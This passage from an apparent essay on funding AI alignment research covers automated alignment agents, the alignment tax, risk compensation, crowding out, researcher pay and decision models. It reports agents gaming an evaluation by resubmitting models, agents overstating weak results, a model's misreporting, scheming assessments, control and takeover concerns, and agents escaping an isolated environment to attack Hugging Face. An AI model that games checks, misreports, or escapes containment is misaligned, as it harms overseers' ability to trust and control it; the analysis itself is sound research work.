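For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

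Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a fair contest. The agents could test a method and improve it, while the people had to submit theirs without seeing a result. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both improved the model and passed the checks on its other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The $4 an hour covers running Claude but not the graphics processors that trained the models. Leading researchers at AI companies might also have done better than the 28 people in the study.

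In a smaller study, the agents' task was closer to real alignment work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on Petri's tests of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only those ten failures.

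The agents' cheap work also drew on years of human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach that people published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. If this result holds up, publishing research now makes later automated research more productive, so the two are not simply substitutes.

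### How much research AI systems do already

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements of automated research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. In the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

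Anthropic rates its research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

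Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion that AI systems directed. The higher share weakly suggests that safety research at Anthropic is not lagging behind in automation. But the figures cover only one week, and computing power is a poor measure of research that mostly takes people's time.

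These figures measure how much work the agents do, and better alignment methods may not follow at the same pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now hold up Anthropic's engineering because they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

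1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time, the whole job would go only five times faster.

Company evidence also needs outside checks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey about using the company's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

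AI agents looked much less capable as researchers in an outside experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

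The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed hypotheses much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, they added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

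Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, Opus 4.8 was the main model in both experiments, so a difference between models can't explain why the agents did well in one and badly in the other. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a defined failure, a set of tests and a score after every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues left their agents to decide what evidence would answer the question and when an approach had failed.

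Waiting is more attractive to a funder for research into fixes for failures that people can already measure, because agents can already search for those fixes cheaply. There is much less evidence that agents can find new failures or tell whether a test measures the right thing.

### What people have to prepare first

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why these gaps could be dangerous. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before releasing a new generation, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the new agents are scheming. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the current agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

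Parts of the work have no clear standard of success, and people often misjudge them. For example, a developer cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do great harm. Researchers have to study honesty tests or weaker models instead, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. If AI agents learn to make such judgements from people's approval, as in preference learning, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

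Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer starts with a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming and receives ten reassuring papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025. If they all rely on the same unproven assumption and so count as only one result, it falls to 1 in 3. Agents that share training are likely to make related mistakes, and they can write far more papers than people have time to check.

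Human researchers make such mistakes too, and other sciences correct them over time by trying ideas out. Bowkis and colleagues think this may not be possible in alignment, because a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. They want researchers to find ways for people to supervise work they can't easily judge, and to learn when training on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Researchers could start now by having non-experts use AI help to judge questions that normally only experts can answer, then comparing their judgements with the experts'.

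This is a good argument for doing some, but not all, of the research before automation. Agents could help with the studies that Bowkis and colleagues propose, as long as people already know the correct answers. Agents could also search for better ways to monitor other agents, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But somebody has to be able to check the first automated results before a developer relies on them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would be harder to catch.

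### Will the alignment tax rise or fall?

As AI systems become more capable, the alignment tax on each new one could rise or fall. More capable systems have more ways to misbehave, and people find their work harder to judge, which raises the tax. Cheaper AI labour lowers it. The balance between these effects can change over time.

Suppose a developer spends $90 million on automated alignment work for one generation of models and $10 million on people who check it. Each new generation needs four times as much of both. The price per unit of automated work falls by 90% each generation, while the price per unit of checking stays the same. The second generation then costs $76 million, with $36 million for automated work and $40 million for checking. The third costs $174 million, with $14 million for automated work and $160 million for checking.

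In this example, cheap AI labour lowers the cost at first, but human checking soon accounts for almost all of what remains. Research that lets people check twice as much in an hour would save $5 million on the first generation and $80 million on the third. The saving grows because the research reduces the cost of human checking, which automation does not. The tax could still fall as a share of development costs if those costs grew faster. If AI systems learned to check the work reliably, checking would get cheaper too.

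A developer may also run out of time before it runs out of money. Agents that can do alignment research can probably also speed up the development of more capable systems. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capability research may always be easier to automate, because developers can judge it by objective measures such as revenue and can recover from its failures, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be mistaken. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try a new method about every half-hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

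The period in which AI agents are good enough to do most alignment research, but not yet too capable for people to supervise, could therefore be short. OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026 and wants an automated researcher 18 months later. If a method for checking the agents' work takes three consecutive six-month steps, a team that starts when the intern arrives will finish just as the period ends, even with an unlimited budget. Serial depth matters much more on this timeline than it did on Ord's timeline of several decades.

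Slowing down could gain a developer time, but it doesn't automatically move resources into alignment. In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI cut the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

Nobody knows whether the period will come or how long it will last. If the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found persist, people will have to do the difficult research themselves, and waiting for agents to do it would waste years. If the weaknesses disappear quickly, agents could soon take over much of the research, but people would have less time to prepare ways of checking it. Work is clearly worth leaving to later agents only if it fixes a measurable failure, takes little effort, and isn't needed for today's systems.

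The table sorts research by whether delay is likely to help or hurt. It doesn't show how much to spend each year, because working that out requires a model of costs and dates.

| Type of research | Effect of delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes for failures that good tests already measure | Helps, unless current systems need the fix | Agents can already search for fixes cheaply |
| Techniques tied to a design that developers may abandon | Usually helps | The results may not transfer to later systems |
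| Monitoring that depends on readable reasoning | Hurts | Later models may not reason readably |
| Finding new failures and building tests for them | Hurts, though researchers must renew the tests | Agents need something to measure their methods against |
| Ways to supervise work that people can't easily judge | Hurts | Developers need them before they rely on automated research |
| Finding out whether a leading method will fail | Hurts | An early answer can redirect more of the later work |
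| Training new researchers | Hurts, but recruits who arrive just before the deadline add little | Trained people can work, and train others, for longer |
| Theory that assumes no particular design | Unclear | It may outlast changes in AI, but its practical value is uncertain |

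## Can safety research fail to lower risk, or raise it?

Good research can still improve safety less than its results suggest. It may speed up AI development by helping companies sell AI, or encourage them to build riskier systems. It may replace safety work that others would have done. If few people can do the research, extra funding may mostly raise their pay.

### When a safer system is also a better product

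Capability spillover happens when safety research makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. The usual example is preference learning, which helped turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic credited the method with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

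Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant the public could easily use. He compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on good answers and the other with reinforcement learning, and called the difference real but modest. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. The critic thought the effect was larger, because the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building such systems and might count for three to five times as much as other AI investment.

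Even rough guesses like these can be compared with the benefits. If general AI is ten years away and safety research proceeds at a steady pace, having it arrive four weeks early loses 0.8 percent of the research. The method makes up for this loss if it makes the rest of the research about 0.8 percent more productive. With only two years left, the required gain is about 4 percent. If the true acceleration is five times as large, the required gains are 4 percent with ten years left and 24 percent with two, because in the two-year case the remaining 84 weeks have to make up for the 20 lost. The lost weeks may also be unusually valuable, because researchers would have spent them on systems close to the dangerous ones.

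Christiano's main defence was that safety researchers need usable systems too. They cannot study how a model misleads its raters until someone has trained a model on ratings, and more ambitious proposals such as debate use much of the same machinery. This is a good reason to build the first such systems, but a weaker reason to keep improving them in 2026, when researchers already have many capable assistants to study.

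One response to spillover is to favour research that adds little to general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to report their work's side effects on capability, and *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends methods that improve safety independently of a model's scale. But research that lowers the alignment tax often does so by making a safe design perform better, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends. Its example is chain of thought, which improves a model's performance and makes the model easier to oversee.

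A safety method's effect on risk depends partly on whether it also improves unaligned systems. Suppose an aligned system scores 80 on some measure of performance and an unaligned one scores 100, an alignment tax of 20 points. A method that raises only the aligned system's score, to 90, halves the tax without making the most capable system more capable. A method that raises both scores by 10 leaves the tax unchanged and brings more powerful AI sooner.

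### Developers that take back the gain

People sometimes take more risks with a technology when it becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to his, found little or no such effect.

An AI developer could offset a safety improvement by building a more capable system. Suppose a developer accepts a 5 percent risk of catastrophe from each system, and the risk is proportional to capability. A new method then halves the risk at every level of capability. If the developer keeps to its original plan, the risk falls to 2.5 percent. If it moves straight to a system twice as capable, the risk is 5 percent again, so the method has sped up development without lowering the risk. If it releases two such systems a year instead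 of one, the yearly risk rises to 9.75 percent.

The result is also worse if the developer overrates the method. If the method cuts risk by only a fifth, but the developer thinks it cuts risk by half and so doubles the system's capability, the risk rises to 8 percent.

Safety research can also do harm by making a system just safe enough to release. In the table, research halves a system's risk, the developer has the same 5 percent limit, and nobody else releases a similar system.

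| Risk before the research | Risk after | Does the developer release the system? | Risk people face from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | No, with or without the research | Stays at zero |
| 8% | 4% | Only with the research | Rises from zero to 4% |
| 4% | 2% | Yes, with or without the research | Falls from 4% to 2% |

The middle case is bad for society if a 4 percent risk outweighs the system's benefits. The developer may release the system anyway, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Human extinction, for instance, would prevent future generations from existing, and no company counts that as a loss.

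If AI failures get worse gradually, safety research that corrects some of them reduces the harm at each stage. The research is more likely to fail to lower risk, or to raise it, if failures are abrupt and alignment is very hard. For example, a company might be unable to sell a household robot that sometimes injures people until safety research stops the injuries. It could then sell millions, become more confident, and spend the profits on a far more capable system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize control. The research that stopped the injuries would not have prevented this.

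Theoretical research is less likely to help sell today's products, and companies are less likely to do it. Funding it therefore adds more to the total amount of safety research, but the research could also supply the last step that makes a dangerous system profitable. A funder who can't tell whether a programme lowers or raises risk might continue it because stopping a programme is easier than starting one. But it may be hard to stop, since people whose jobs depend on it have reasons to defend it.

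A fixed risk limit is only an assumption about how developers behave. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) derives a developer's choice from what it wants. In his model, a laboratory chooses how capable to make a system, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The laboratory values a good outcome at C + k and a catastrophe at zero, where k is the value of life without the AI system. It therefore maximises

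(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The laboratory's best choice is to set capability, C, to S − k if the amount of safety work, S, is greater than k, and to zero otherwise. If k is zero, the laboratory raises capability in proportion to safety work, and the risk stays at 63 percent whatever S is. If k is 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 triples capability from 1 to 3 and raises the risk from 39 to 53 percent. These percentages follow from the formula and are not forecasts, but they show that a rational developer can respond to safety work by taking more risk.

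The result depends on the laboratory always having much to gain from more capability. Trammell compares this with flying. When aircraft were too dangerous for ordinary travel, few people flew, so few could die in crashes. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making mass air travel possible, but later ones greatly reduced the risk per flight. Passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot, so airlines had little reason to trade the extra safety for speed. A racing driver has more reason to make that trade, because going slightly faster may win the race.

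Risk compensation therefore matters most when safety concerns are holding a developer back. A commenter on Trammell's essay doubted that this was true of AI companies at the time, but it fits them better now. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. A method that fixed Astra's misreporting would probably bring its release forward.

Competition can make companies more likely to offset safety gains by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems and outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But if companies already make their systems as capable as they practically can, a safety improvement always lowers risk. Safety research may therefore help most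 when companies care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk possible but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions.

Other work supports the idea that competition encourages risk. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the market. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. Neither result shows how a real company would respond to a better safety method.

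The harm done by the extra speed is less clear. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models danger as rising with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level. A laboratory that speeds up reaches each level of capability with less of this knowledge but spends fewer months there, so the effect on risk depends on which change matters more.

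A developer might instead limit how much usefulness it will give up for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers such developers. If a company will sacrifice 10 percent of a system's usefulness and each safety measure reduces usefulness by 5 percent, it adopts two measures. If research halves the loss from each measure, the company can adopt four, and it uses none of the gain to move faster. Redwood Research cautions that real developers do not necessarily choose measures by how much safety they add for the usefulness lost.

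A funder who expects risk compensation can choose research that is harder to offset. Trammell suggests improving the safety of systems that companies will release anyway, while doing less for the more capable systems they are holding back. Evaluations can also help if they show a developer that it has underestimated the risk. A government could cap capability, so that developers cannot respond to extra safety by building more powerful systems.

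### Work that somebody else would have done

Safety research on systems about to be released has a different weakness, which is that outside funding may displace a company's own. A company gains from safety research that protects its brand or prevents lawsuits, so it has reason to fund this research until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If a charity pays for some of it, the company's next dollar of safety spending earns less, and the company may move money into capabilities. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which the developer changes the system it builds.

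Safety research may also displace later safety work by preventing the public failures that would have served as early warnings. When an AI system does something alarming, companies and governments can respond with more safety work. If that work prevents further failures, people become less worried and the effort falls again.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment, found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). OpenAI tightened its security rules in August. If outside researchers had quietly prevented the attack, the company might have kept its old rules longer.

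Safety work funded by a charity can displace some of the work companies would have done. Suppose companies spend an extra r dollars whenever the total amount of safety work falls by one dollar, because more things go wrong. If a charity adds a dollar of work, companies cut back, and the total rises by only 1/(1 + r) dollars, which is 50 cents if r = 1 and 20 cents if r = 4. The total always rises in this example. For the charity's work to do harm, it would have to prevent an incident that would have triggered a much larger response, such as an international treaty.

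This argument does not apply to research that has little effect on how often or how visibly today's systems fail. The main examples are ambitious alignment methods for much more capable systems and ways to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty. Evaluations that expose misalignment can raise concern, but they may also lead a company to fix a problem before it causes a more visible incident.

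AI control, meaning measures that stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, is a harder case. By this argument, it is better to develop control methods early but not use them until systems could take over without them. After that point control is essential, because the next failure might be a takeover that leaves nobody able to respond. But a company would have to recognise soon enough that its systems had reached that point, and relying on this would be risky.

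Waiting for failures also has drawbacks, because incidents hurt people and the response may address only the faults that the public saw. The response also depends on earlier research, since a company can install a tested safeguard within weeks of an incident but may need years to invent one. Some of the most dangerous failures give no warning. If a model hides its goals successfully, no public alarm will prompt companies to look for them, so research on detecting hidden goals displaces much less of the work that alarm would otherwise prompt.

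Companies responded to visible failures in 2026, which supports the first half of the displacement argument. The second half is that companies cut safety work when failures become rare. The events of 2026 are poor evidence for that, because there has been no long period with few failures since.

### More money for the same researchers

Funding also buys less research if it mainly raises pay. Romer (2001) explains in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* that if researchers are the only input, spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage, so if the number of researchers is fixed, a larger budget only raises the wage.

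Economists measure the response of supply with an elasticity, e. If pay rises by 1 percent, the amount of labour rises by about e percent. Write labour as L and pay as w. Then L is proportional to w^e, and the budget B is wL. Solving for labour and pay gives

L ∝ B^(e/(1+e)) and w ∝ B^(1/(1+e))

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget raises labour by 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)) and pay by 59 percent (a factor of 2^(2/3)).

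| Elasticity of supply | Extra labour when the budget doubles | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

If the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay is 0.5, adding one researcher costs the field three times that person's salary, because everyone else's pay rises too. A small funder may not notice, since it pays one salary and other employers bear most of the extra cost.

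In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data and found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending went on salaries, and the supply of researchers responded little to pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of how effective such funding was might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also made research more expensive for companies without government support, which displaced some private research.

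In AI, some of that displacement could be useful. If a safety organisation hires someone who would otherwise have made models more capable, capability research loses a worker. Safety research gains little, though, when the new hire comes from another safety organisation.

Experienced researchers appear to be scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was struggling to hire enough of them despite substantial funding, Business Standard reported in September 2026. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It later secured about $71 million in new commitments over six months. In May, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

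Public bodies pay much less. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000–109,000 in the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on advanced AI, and $126,000–175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute.

All these employers compete with the rest of the AI industry. Jacobs reports in *In Silicon Valley's AI war, top researchers now command multi-million dollar paychecks* that senior AI researchers could expect $3–7 million a year in 2025, roughly 50 percent more than in 2022. McAleese estimated that the technical AI safety workforce doubled over the same period. If safety pay also rose by 50 percent and caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.7. But many people probably joined because AI had become more important or new training programmes had opened, so the response to pay alone was probably smaller.

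Charitable funding will be about 3.3 times as large in 2026 as in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s totals. If all of it paid for labour and charities were the only employers, a labour supply elasticity of 0.5 would give 48 percent more labour at 2.2 times the pay, while an elasticity of 2 would give 2.2 times the labour at 48 percent more pay. Neither calculation is a forecast, because some of the money buys computing power and companies employ many of the researchers.

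The supply of researchers can grow more over several years than in one, because people have time to train. Romer favoured spending public money on training scientists as well as hiring them. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, even where organisations had money. It also found that three-month fellowships were often too short to show who could work independently.

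*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) considers IT consulting as another source of workers, since some companies in the industry each employ hundreds of thousands of people. Consultants could help with engineering and testing, but it isn't clear they would fill the shortage of people who can choose research questions and supervise others.

AI agents could also take over some of the work, so funders could buy computing power instead of bidding up salaries. But the people MATS interviewed said senior engineers use these tools far more effectively than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. Until agents can judge their own work, funders who spend more on them will also need more of the experienced people who are already scarce.

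## How can a model let a decision change the odds it faces?

Many models of decisions under uncertainty treat the odds as fixed. A farmer choosing when to harvest has to allow for rain, but her choice doesn't change the chance of rain, so her uncertainty is exogenous. Alignment research is supposed to improve the odds or reveal the answer sooner, so its funder faces uncertainty that is decision-dependent, or endogenous. An early paper on the subject, *A class of stochastic programs with decision dependent random elements* (1998), describes such problems as significantly more difficult to solve.

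### What a decision can change

*Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira) uses the example of a car engine. Servicing the engine makes a breakdown less likely. Inspecting it doesn't itself change the chance of a breakdown, but it helps the owner decide whether to service the engine.

Decisions can affect probabilities, parameters or information structures, according to *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019). Each of these effects matches one effect of alignment research. The examples in the table use the hypothetical developer who needs a $1 billion method in 2030.

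| What research changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities: the chances of the possible outcomes | The method's chance of working rises from 50 to 60 percent | Alignment is likelier to succeed |
| Parameters: the numbers that describe each outcome | The cost of applying the method falls to $600 million | Alignment is cheaper |
| Information structure: what the decision-maker knows, and when | A test shows in 2028 whether the method works | The developer knows sooner |

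Herrala and colleagues classify problems by what a decision changes. In Type 1 problems it changes probabilities or outcomes, and in Type 2 problems it changes information. Type 3 problems combine the two types. Alignment research is often Type 3, since trying a method on a small model may improve the method and show whether it is likely to fail on a larger one.

If research might produce a cheaper method, a modeller can represent that research either as lowering the cost directly or as raising the chance of the lower of two possible costs.

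### Spending that changes the odds

Suppose aligning a future system will cost either $20 million or $100 million, depending on whether researchers find an efficient method in time. If the chance of the low cost is 0.3 whatever anyone spends, the expected cost in millions is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76

Research costing R million adds R to this total and buys nothing, so the best budget is zero.

Now suppose that research raises the chance of the low cost to

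p(R) = 1 − 0.7e^(−R/10)

With no research the chance is still 0.3. Each $10 million of research then removes 63 percent of the remaining chance of the high cost. The developer pays 20 in any case and another 80 if the cost turns out to be high, so the total expected cost is

R + 20 + 80 × 0.7e^(−R/10) = R + 20 + 56e^(−R/10)

The first dollar of research lowers the expected later cost by $5.60, and each further dollar lowers it by less. The funder should stop when another dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when 5.6e^(−R/10) = 1, so R = 10 ln 5.6, or about 17.2.

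| Research budget ($ million) | Chance of the low cost | Expected later cost ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 58% | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 74% | 40.6 | 50.6 |
| 17.2 | 87.5% | 30.0 | 47.2 |
| 30 | 97% | 22.8 | 52.8 |

A modeller who treated the odds as fixed would recommend no research and expect to pay $76 million, although spending $17.2 million on research would lower the expected total to $47.2 million. The exact budget matters less than the decision to spend, because any budget between $12 million and $24 million gives an expected total within $2 million of the lowest.

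Salo and colleagues point out that modellers have often rewritten such problems so that the odds no longer depend on the decision. In this example, the modeller can draw a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and make the cost low if the number is below p(R). Research then changes which numbers lead to the low cost but doesn't affect the number drawn. The rewritten problem is equivalent to the original, so the best budget is still 17.2 and the modeller still has to know p(R).

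### Spending that only reveals the cost

Early information has value only if the planner has a choice, so suppose the odds stay at 0.3 but the planner can either align the system or abandon it at a loss of $60 million.

A planner who has to choose blind compares an expected cost of 76 for alignment with 60 for giving up, and gives up. A planner who learns the cost first pays 20 if it is low and gives up if it is high. The expected cost is then

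0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 48

The difference, $12 million, is the value of the information. It is the most the planner should pay for research that reveals the cost without changing it.

An imperfect test is worth less. If the test is right 80 percent of the time, whether the cost is low or high, a good result raises the chance of the low cost from 30 to 63 percent, and the planner goes ahead at an expected cost of about $49 million. After a bad result, the planner gives up, which costs $60 million. The expected cost over both results is $56 million, so the test is worth $4 million. A test that is right only 70 percent of the time is worth nothing, because a good result raises the chance of the low cost to only 50 percent. Aligning the system would then cost $60 million on average, the same as giving up.

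The value of a perfect test also depends on the odds before the test. It peaks at $20 million when the chance of the low cost is 50 percent, because a planner without the test would then have no reason to prefer either option. With the best research budget, that chance is 87.5 percent and the test is worth only $5 million, because the planner would go ahead in most cases anyway.

This links the two kinds of research. A planner who can improve the odds but has no test spends 17.2 on doing so and then aligns the system, for a total of 47.2. With a free, perfect test, the planner can give up if the cost turns out to be high, losing 60 instead of 100, so the total is R + 20 + 28e^(−R/10). The best budget falls to 10.3 and the total to 40.3. Compared with giving up at once, improving the odds alone saves 12.8 and the test alone saves 12, but together they save 19.7. A funder who valued the two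 projects separately and added the results would overstate their combined value by about a quarter.

### Decisions in several steps

Funders can revise their budgets as results arrive. The usual way to model this is with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the lowest expected cost from today onwards comes from choosing the action that minimises today's cost plus the expected cost of acting as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

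V_t(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s is the current state, such as how well the available methods work, and a is the action, such as this year's research budget. The term c(s, a) is today's cost, and V_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from date t onwards. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′. This chance can depend on the action a, so the equation already allows for decisions that change the odds. The sum covers every possible s′, and a planner who cares less about later costs can multiply it by a discount factor.

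A modeller solves the equation backwards from the last date. Return to the developer who has to align the system at either cost, and suppose that research now happens in two rounds, with a check after the first to see whether the cost is already low. If it is, the developer stops and pays 20. If it is still high, spending R₂ in the second round gives a total from then on of

R₂ + 20 + 80e^(−R₂/10)

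This is lowest at R₂ = 20.8, where it equals 50.8. The high cost after the first round is therefore 30.8 worse than the low one, and the total at the start is

R₁ + 20 + 30.8 × 0.7e^(−R₁/10)

The best first budget is 7.7, less than half the 17.2 that was best without a check. The cost is still high in about one case in three, and the developer then spends another 20.8. The research is no more productive than before, but the total expected cost falls from 47.2 to 37.7 because the developer spends the larger sum only when it is needed.

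### Why fixed scenario trees fail

Stochastic programming, a common method for planning under uncertainty, often represents the future as a scenario tree. The modeller draws a branch for each possible outcome at each date and assigns it a probability. Software then finds the best decision at each point in the tree. The modeller also requires the decision to be the same in any two scenarios that the planner can't yet tell apart, so that the software can't use knowledge of the future.

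Research that changes the odds does not fit into such a tree, because the modeller must enter the probabilities before the software chooses the budget. In the first example, the probability of the low-cost branch is 0.3 with no research and 0.875 with the best budget. If the modeller makes the probability a variable, the software has to multiply it by costs that depend on later decisions, which are also variables. Such a problem can have solutions that are better than all similar ones but not the best overall, and many standard methods can stop at one of these.

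Research also complicates the model when it reveals information. The probabilities stay fixed, but an earlier decision determines when the planner can tell two scenarios apart. *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Pantuso, 2021) describes a company that learns the size of a gas reservoir only after installing facilities there. The model must therefore require the same decisions in two scenarios only until the company has installed the facilities that would tell them apart.

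The number of rules grows very quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. Ten quantities with two possible values each give 1,024 scenarios and 523,776 pairs of scenarios, and each pair may need a rule at each date. Many of these rules are redundant. Herrala and colleagues cite earlier work on production planning in which removing redundant rules made the problem about 99 percent smaller, but the software still could not find the best solution in a reasonable time.

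Pantuso keeps the tree, but at each point it branches first by the odds a decision produces and then by the outcome. This works if decisions can produce only a limited number of sets of odds. The tree can still become very large. With five possible budgets and three outcomes at each of four stages, it has 15⁴, or 50,625, endpoints.

### Dynamic programming and its approximations

Dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation backwards, easily handles odds that depend on decisions, but it needs a value for every possible state. Suppose a model tracks progress on three alignment methods, the capability of the best AI system, the number of trained researchers and the available computing power. With 20 levels for each, it has 20⁶, or 64 million, states, and the computer has to compare all possible budgets in each state at every date. Adding another quantity with 20 levels makes the task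 20 times as large, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Approximate dynamic programming uses a formula to estimate the future value of any state, instead of calculating a value for every state. *An approximate dynamic programming framework for modeling global climate policy* (Webster, Santen and Parpas, 2011) develops a version for climate policy. The method first simulates many possible futures with a wide range of decisions and random events, and fits the formula to the results. It then simulates more futures, choosing the best decision at each stage according to the current formula and correcting the formula after each run, until the estimates stabilize.

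Because the simulation runs forwards, it can easily include odds that depend on decisions. Once the program has chosen a budget, it draws the next outcome from the odds that budget produces. But if no version of the formula can match the true values, the estimates may settle on the wrong answer, and Webster and colleagues warn that this is difficult to detect. They therefore compared the formula with a more flexible method that estimates each value from nearby simulated points. This method may be slower, but a disagreement between the two can show that the formula is unsuitable.

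### Influence diagrams

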